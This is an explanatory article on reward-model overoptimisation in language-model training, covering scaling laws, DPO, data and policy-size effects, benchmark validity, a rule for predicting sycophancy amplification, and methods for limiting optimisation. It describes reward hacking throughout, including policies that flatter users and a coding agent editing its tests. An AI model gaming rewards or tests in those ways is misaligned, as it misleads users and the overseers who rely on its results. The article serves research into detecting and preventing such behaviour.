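R(d) is the average gold reward, measured from the reference policy's average. The constant α governs the initial improvement, and γ (β in the paper) governs how quickly the improvement erodes. Each method has its own constants, which also depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

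| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2γ) | e^(α/γ − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4γ) | γ·e^(α/γ − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The KL at which reinforcement learning peaks is hard to predict because the exponential can turn a small error in the fitted constants into a very large error in the estimate. With illustrative values of α = 1 and γ = 0.30, the peak is at 106 nats, and lowering γ by 10%, to 0.27, moves it to 223 nats. The same change moves the best-of-n peak by only 23%.

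The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the starting point, but the team kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

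**Reward-model size.** Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only γ fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute α to ordinary noise in the proxy and γ mostly to its failures on unfamiliar outputs. On their interpretation, larger reward models are more robust to such outputs.

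**Data.** Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Repeating the data barely helped. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold of about 2,000, more data improved every proxy. This threshold may not hold generally, because other results inside OpenAI contradicted the finding that it doesn't depend on model size.

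**Policy size.** The team also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

In these experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the size of the KL penalty. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

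### Preference training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It rearranges the exponential tilt to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Z(x) terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, so training can fit the policy's own probabilities to the recorded preferences. Since the policy has no separate proxy to exploit, one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

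In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found overoptimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty coefficients for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, though IPO was the least affected. With weak penalties, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

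The training data leaves such a policy poorly constrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contains two contradictory comparisons of those two. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, which give most of the probability to a response that nobody has judged.

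Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The formulas are therefore useful for smoothing a measured curve, but it is too uncertain which one is right to extrapolate far beyond the measurements. With 256 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the position of any single peak is approximate. The decline is more certain because it appeared with every method.

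### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how their constants change with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It combines the two limits on the gain in true reward described earlier, one from the KL budget K and the other from the number of comparisons M:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

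As before, σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed true rewards, and p is the fraction of responses that are admissible for a given prompt. The gain therefore grows at most in proportion to √min(log M, K) when M is large and p is fixed. The proof bounds the gain separately by K and by M.

The bound from K uses a standard inequality. The average of any function f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive t. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

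The bound from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for the prompt. Every other response has average expected reward, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A matching construction shows that the bound is nearly tight. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the admissible responses at random and keeps the best, which uses at most K nats of KL divergence. For large budgets, the result is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM).

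The theorem predicts a ceiling on the gain but no downturn, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and maximising that estimate can't lower the expected true reward. Real proxies are less accurate, particularly on outputs unlike their training data, and those errors must cause the fall after the peak.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward for any n up to 8,192. They then repeated this with an approximate exponential tilt. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

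Additional data therefore brings slow returns. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 25%, from 2.83 to 3.55. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add 17%. The gold reward may not rise by these exact percentages because the fitted lines have an intercept. The intercept is probably negative, since a proxy learns little from a few hundred comparisons, and if so the percentage gain is larger.

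The experiment doesn't establish that the square root is correct. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) never departs from a straight line in log M by more than about 4% of its total rise. The results for the exponential tilt show how little separates the two:

| Proxy size | Labels | Variation explained by √(log M) | By log M | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 99.1% | 98.8% | 1.000 |
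| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 94.7% | 94.9% | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 1.000 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.002 |

The noisy labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square root of log M was significantly better for both larger proxies with exact labels. With noisy labels, which are closer to human data, it was slightly worse for the smallest proxy under both optimisation methods. The uncertainty matters little for planning, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would bring as much as the previous hundredfold increase under log M, and 83% as much under its square root.

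A larger problem is that M reflects the number of prompts as well as the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The theorem also fits the experiment only loosely. The evaluation prompts were new, so their responses did not appear in the training comparisons, and a theory that treats all unseen responses as average would, read literally, predict no gain. Even with p = 1, the upper bound implies that the 8-nat limit on best-of-n becomes the binding constraint above about 1,500 comparisons, yet the gold reward kept rising with more data. The gold rewards were also skewed in all four prompts the team examined. The logarithmic trend is therefore best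 treated as an empirical finding about these models. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and full policy training to future work.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another gold-reward experiment that supports the general direction of these results. The researchers scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced when the proxy had less training data or noisier labels. Some proxies had no useful range because the gold reward fell as soon as best-of-n selection began.

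### Whether a more capable policy adds pressure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give reason to doubt that a peak measured on a small policy will hold for a larger one. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote both the true reward and nine flawed proxies, so they needed no gold model. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing network size by factors of 100 to 10,000.

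For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slows the cars behind. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road instead, a change that tests on smaller networks would not have revealed. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and average speed rose, but average journey time rose too, because the car on the slip road never reached its destination.

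Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues gave traffic agents finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. A steady proxy score therefore doesn't show that a more capable agent is behaving the same way. Some of the losses depend on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the glucose simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk and count as failures only because the true reward was the cost of treatment.

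These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, but the two experiments held different things fixed. Gao and colleagues compared their policies at equal KL divergence, and both were language models that could already write fluent answers. Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, with no limit on how far they moved, and the larger networks found strategies that the smaller ones did not. Both results can be true if size has little effect until it makes a new exploit possible. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so they could easily have missed such a threshold.

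In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimised soonest. But in direct preference training the policy also acts as the reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy too. The result therefore doesn't show that larger policies are safer with a given reward.

More recent tests with fixed rewards give mixed results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini rewarded each answer by checking it against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the team measured the share of newly satisfied criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result.

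The peak quality a policy reaches depends on the judge used to train it, so a peak measured with one judge is a poor guide to the peak with another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to measure quality and smaller models as the training judges. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, enlarging a judge that gives only a verdict improved the policy's gold rating, even once the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale used for chess players, then fell to 501 by step 460. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, it peaked at 961.

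*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies sometimes hack less, in models that take images with text, although hacking persisted at 32 billion parameters. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of optimisation pressure. A limit measured in training steps shouldn't be transferred to a larger policy, because KL divergence grows at different rates in policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than their smaller one after the same number of steps. There is better evidence for transferring a limit measured in KL divergence, but only between policies that exploit the reward in the same ways, and none of these language-model tests used a policy above 32 billion parameters. The safest course is to repeat the measurement with the policy that will be trained.

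### When the gold reward shares the proxy's errors

The main limitation of all experiments that use a gold model is that a model, rather than a person, judges the outputs. The proxy learns the gold model's mistakes from its labels, and optimisation that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. Suppose the gold score is the true value plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a further error. If the true value and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an output with proxy score u has an expected gold score of 2u/3 but an expected true value of only u/3. Half of the measured improvement would then be an error that the experiment can't detect. Shared mistakes can also hide a downturn, so the measured peak is more likely to overstate how much optimisation is safe than to understate it.

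Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In one of their samples, the prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the policy answered "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 30,000, best-of-n selected a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. On this prompt, the experiment would record the extra optimisation as an improvement.

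Choosing a gold model from a different family reduces the overlap. Gao and colleagues built all their models on GPT-3, whereas Aouad and colleagues judged Qwen proxies with a gold model derived from Llama. Using a panel of models from several developers reduces it further, but the panel can still share an error that comes from the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they graded against the list of criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete by the list's standard but less accurate, concise and relevant, and a gold reward built on the same list would not have detected this decline.

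A gold model can also be wrong about the outputs that matter most. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge matched 79% of held-out preferences between human-written stories, with the preferences inferred from Reddit votes. They point out that this doesn't show that its scores match people's preferences for stories a policy writes after optimisation. For those stories, a rise or fall in the gold reward might reflect the judge's own errors.

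People can check the curve at a few points, even if they can't label all of it. With 400 comparisons between two versions of a policy, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop from 50% to 43% fairly reliably. The most useful comparison is between the policy at the gold model's peak and the policies shortly before and after it. If people prefer the earlier policy to the one at the peak, the gold model's peak comes too late.

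## Checking a reward before training on it

Finding the peak requires a gold reward and many optimisation runs, so developers usually start with a simpler test, accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward scores the better output higher. Because accuracy averages over typical outputs, it can miss errors in the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones optimisation selects.

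A serious flaw in a proxy can barely change its accuracy. The earlier proxy with one flawed output in a thousand ranks 74.9% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75.0% without the flaw, because only about one pair in 500 contains a flawed output. Yet picking the output that the flawed proxy scores highest out of 1,000 gives a worse result than picking one at random.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimisation, according to the summary in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

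Accuracy also depends on whose outputs the comparisons contain. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that training applies the reward only to the current policy's outputs, so accuracy measured on other models' outputs can be misleading. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can train a policy very slowly. If the reward gives almost the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce, training gets little signal about which to favour. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. This variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the same reward may separate one policy's outputs much better than another's. Low variance makes training slow but not harmful, and it doesn't affect best-of-n, which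 uses only the ranking.

### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven other tasks. Average benchmark score and average performance on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87. But choosing from 16 responses applies at most 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure, so this result is weak evidence about strong optimisation.

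The benchmark was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy, from the Tulu family, against 17 reward models. The policy scored 54.1 before training. Leaving out three deliberately poor reward models, the results were:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
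| Two from the policy's own family, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from another family | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models from a different family than the policy were the best at choosing among 16 responses but the worst for training the policy. Among reward models from the policy's own family, one that scored 50 on the benchmark worked as well for training as one that scored 69. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to train a policy well, and they advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results show the policy's peak performance but not any decline afterwards.

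The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance.

Better benchmark design can help check a reward before training on it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used each of 14 public reward models to choose among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to about 5.9 nats. They plotted the proxy reward and the share of correct answers against the square root of the KL divergence, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the correctness curve. They call this ratio the degree of overoptimisation, although it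 measures any mismatch between the curves and can be large before correctness starts to fall.

The team then built 16 small benchmarks from the same problems and checked how well scores on each predicted the ratio. These five, with one of their two policies, show the pattern:

| Correct response | Incorrect responses | Variation in the ratio explained |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 3% |
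| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 18% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well on the first benchmark just by preferring short answers. In the last benchmark, the correct response had to outscore all nine incorrect ones. When the team averaged nine comparisons instead, the figure dropped from 94% to 85%. The stricter rule probably works better because it compares the correct response with the highest-scoring wrong answer, the one selection would find.

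Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only by how well it predicts their ratio. One benchmark design explained about 90% of the variation in the ratio but 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. Another design explained over 83% of the variation in those results. With only 14 reward models, that difference could be chance, but the advice is still sensible because the ratio comes from best-of-n sampling and may not transfer to other methods.

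### Which outputs training makes more common

A benchmark gives one number for a reward model. A developer also needs to know which failures the reward will encourage in the policy they plan to train, and can use the exponential tilt to predict them.

Divide the reference policy's outputs for a prompt into classes, such as correct answers and different kinds of wrong answer. Let p_c be the share of outputs in class c. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to one, so the new share of class c is

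$$p_c(\beta)=\frac{p_c\,M_c}{\sum_k p_k\,M_k},\qquad M_c=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\,\big|\,c\big]$$

where M_c is the average weight of an output in the class. Under weak pressure β is large, and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Writing r̄_c for the class's mean reward and r̄ for the mean over all outputs, M_c is then about 1 + r̄_c/β and the denominator is about 1 + r̄/β. Dividing one by the other gives

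$$\frac{p_c(\beta)}{p_c}\approx 1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}$$

The amplification rule is that **under weak optimisation pressure, a class of outputs becomes more frequent when its mean reward exceeds the average over all outputs.** A class of bad outputs can grow without outscoring the good ones, as long as it outscores the average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and Luo and colleagues later tested it on robots.

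Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are weak and score 0.20, 25% are correct and score 0.70, and 15% are wrong but flatter the user and score 0.65. Every answer in a class gets the same score. The overall mean is 0.39, so the rule predicts that both correct and flattering answers will become more common. At β = 0.2, the weights e^(r/β) are 2.7 for weak answers, 33.1 for correct ones and 25.8 for flattering ones. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 1.63, 8.28 and 3.87, and dividing each by their total of 13.78 gives the new shares:

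| Score of flattering answers | β | Weak | Correct | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 10% | 51% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0% | 38% | 62% |

When flattering answers receive a reward of 0.65, the reward still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so it separates them with 100% accuracy. Yet the share of flattering answers nearly doubles, to a peak of about 28%, because they replace weak answers. It then falls once the average reward over all outputs passes 0.65. Whether this outcome is acceptable depends on how much worse a flattering answer is than a weak one. The total share of wrong answers drops from 75% to 18%, but a medical adviser that confirms patients' mistakes may do more harm than one that gives vague replies.

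At 0.75, the reward still ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in 80% of pairs. The share of correct answers rises to a peak of about 52% near β = 0.15, then falls as flattering answers replace them. A developer who stopped checking at β = 0.2 would see that the share of correct answers had doubled and might reasonably expect more optimisation pressure to help. Even the largest change in the table requires only about one nat of KL divergence, because flattering answers were already common.

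Best-of-n selection depends on how responses rank by reward rather than on the reward values. With n = 2, a class of responses becomes more frequent when its average rank is above the middle of the distribution. As n grows, the top ranks count for more.

### Sycophancy under training on human feedback

Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. Studies had reported that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. Under the rule, weak pressure will increase sycophancy if the reward gives a higher mean score to answers that agree with the false belief than to answers that correct it.

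They trace this difference in scores to the labellers. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers' choices and data is unlimited, the difference in mean scores equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Counting preferences can therefore give the wrong sign for this difference. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such comparisons, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is −0.09. The reward would slightly favour correction, although labellers usually prefer the agreeing answer.

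Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken user belief to factual questions, then instructed a model to write 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. When they scored the answers with the reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

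They then used best-of-n on a different policy. As n grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence for the rule, particularly since the scores came from another model's answers. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the team only compared one trained policy with its starting point and found more sycophancy after training.

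The same mathematics gives a correction, which subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops these answers from becoming more common is β times the logarithm of the ratio of M for agreeing answers to M for all other answers. In the worked example with flattering answers at 0.65 and β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.16. Flattering answers then stay at 15%, and correct answers reach 71% instead of 60%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

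### A checklist

The amplification rule needs only outputs from the initial policy, so a developer can apply it before any training:

1. **Sample the initial policy.** Use the prompts planned for training and draw several outputs for each. Wen and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, more responses per prompt improve a test of a reward model more than extra prompts do.
2. **Label the failures.** Sort the outputs into good ones and specific kinds of failure, such as flattery, invented sources or answers to a different question. The labels must come from people or a trusted check, and not from the reward under test.
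3. **Score every output** with the reward, then subtract the average score for its prompt. Reward models can score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another, and this would make a failure look well rewarded if it mostly occurred on high-scoring prompts.
4. **Compare the means.** Flag any failure whose mean exceeds the average of the outputs it can replace. These are normally all outputs for the same prompt, but Luo and colleagues describe cases in which a failure mainly displaces successes, and there the successes are the right comparison. For a planned β, the full formula also predicts each class's new share.
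5. **Read the highest-scoring outputs.** If a kind of failure is more common there than in the whole sample, strong optimisation will probably amplify it, even if its mean is low.

The last step matters because a mean can hide a few extreme scores. If 2% of the flattering answers in the worked example scored 1.2 and the rest scored 0.30, their mean would be 0.32, below the overall mean of 0.34. Their share would fall from 15% to 13.6% at β = 0.5, but rise to 99.6% at β = 0.05. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticises comparing average proxy and gold rewards for the same reason, and compares the whole distributions of scores instead.

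How far up the reward distribution a developer should look depends on how much optimisation they plan to apply. In best-of-n sampling, about 63% of the selected outputs come from the top 1/n of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by reward. For n = 100, a developer who wants to read 50 outputs from that top 1% has to sample and score about 5,000. The sample needed grows exponentially with KL divergence from the reference policy, so 500 outputs are informative up to about 6 nats at best.

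The checklist's biggest weakness is that it can't detect behaviour the initial policy never shows. If a failure doesn't appear in 500 outputs, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A failure that rare would grow to 99% of outputs at β = 0.05 if it scored 0.5 above everything else.

Training can also produce behaviour that was practically absent at the start. The tilt only reweights existing outputs, whereas a real update changes a network's parameters, so a behaviour learned on one prompt can spread to others. Pan and colleagues' larger traffic agents found a strategy that the smaller ones did not use. Similarly, a coding agent may not try to edit its tests until training has made it competent enough to succeed.

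Developers can partly make up for this by also scoring examples of the failures they fear, which they can write themselves or instruct a model to produce, as Shapira and colleagues did. A high score shows that the reward would encourage the failure if the policy ever produced it, but not how likely the policy is to produce it. The check also misses failures that nobody has thought of. Repeating it on outputs from later checkpoints catches some of these, but only after training has begun.

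## Setting a limit on optimisation

A developer who has measured where a proxy peaks, or found a failure it would reward, can limit optimisation by capping how far the policy moves, how many samples it draws, how much more likely a rare output can become, or how much a single reward model counts. Which limit works best depends on where the proxy's errors are.

### Early stopping and KL limits

The simplest limit is to end training, or stop adding samples, at a chosen KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

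Developers rarely know exactly where the peak is, so the cost of missing it matters. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves give the share of the maximum gain that remains at other distances:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early costs less than stopping too late by the same factor, so an uncertain developer should aim below the estimated peak.

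A KL limit also bounds how much the proxy's average error can change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies Pinsker's inequality. If all the errors lie in an interval of width M, moving the policy by K nats changes their average by at most M√(K/2). When both rewards run from 0 to 1, the errors lie between −1 and 1, so M is 2. At 0.02 nats, the average error can change by at most 0.2. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 19, the bound is 2, the full width of the interval, so it adds no restriction. If the errors are heavy-tailed, M is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

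The direction of a change can matter more than its size. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs and a proxy that overrates the second by one point. Raising the first output's probability to 70% moves the policy by 0.28 nats and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 40% moves the policy by only 0.013 nats but raises the average error to 0.40.

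KL divergence is also usually an average over prompts. A policy with an average divergence of 0.1 nats may have moved 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others, so it is worth checking the prompts with the largest divergence separately.

### Choosing n, or softening the selection

For best-of-n, a developer can choose the limit from a sample of outputs that have both proxy scores and trusted scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method for this called HedgeTune. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1. Since best-of-n returns outputs of rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, the average true reward is

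$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where v(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u. HedgeTune finds the n at which this average stops rising. The developer needs trusted scores only for this one calibration, so they can use a stronger reward model that would be too slow for everyday use.

The average can have more than one turning point as n grows, although the paper states that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose that outputs between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the proxy's ranking are worth 1, the top 0.1% are worth 2, and all others are worth 0. The average is 0.45 at n = 1, 0.76 at n = 4, 0.17 at n = 50 and 1.99 at n = 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The average has at most one peak if v(u) itself rises and then falls. Calculating the whole curve is therefore safer than searching for a single turning point.

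**Soft best-of-n** keeps n fixed and selects output i with probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/β). A very large β gives a random choice, and a β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best β, a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward among the outputs the method returns. One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and an artificial proxy that was correct except on the top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best β gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. It also avoided the decline in true reward with trained proxies of 44 million parameters. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

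The same paper introduces best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples by drawing from a Poisson distribution and adding one. If the rewards are ranks, its KL divergence differs by at most 0.007 nats from that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward. A developer can use it to preview the effect of different KL penalties without training a policy for each, but only at KL divergences that sampling can reach.

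### Making rare outputs harder to amplify

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why best-of-n eventually fails even when the reward is accurate on average. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs can be up to nε². Their average error can therefore be as large as ε√n. More samples make it likelier that the sample contains an excellent output, but they also raise this bound on the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall from an ideal policy is at most about

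$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The coverage C measures how much the ideal policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. If the ideal policy samples evenly from the best 10% of outputs, C is 10.

If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms balance near n = (C/ε)^(2/3). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 100 samples and a shortfall of roughly 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that another method can reduce the shortfall to about ε√C, or 0.03 here, and that no method can do better in the worst case. These figures are only a guide to how the quantities scale, because the true constants are unknown and C and ε differ between prompts.

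Their alternative is a form of **pessimism**, which means giving less weight to rewards that are likely to be wrong. It replaces the exponential weights of the tilt with linear ones:

$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximises the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence:

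$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-1$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² penalises large increases in rare outputs far more heavily. The exponential tilt from the KL penalty raised the earlier flawed output from 0.1% of outputs to 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. With the linear weights from the χ² penalty, the shares are 0.6% and 1.1%, and the flawed output reaches 13% only when β falls to about 0.04. The χ² penalty restricts a rare output just as much when that output really is excellent.

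The algorithm draws n outputs to estimate c(x), then accepts each output with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. Here β sets the limit and n only improves the approximation, so extra computation does not add optimisation pressure. Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-n at n = 8,192 on school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage change in the accuracy of a small language model, with standard errors of about one point:

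| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

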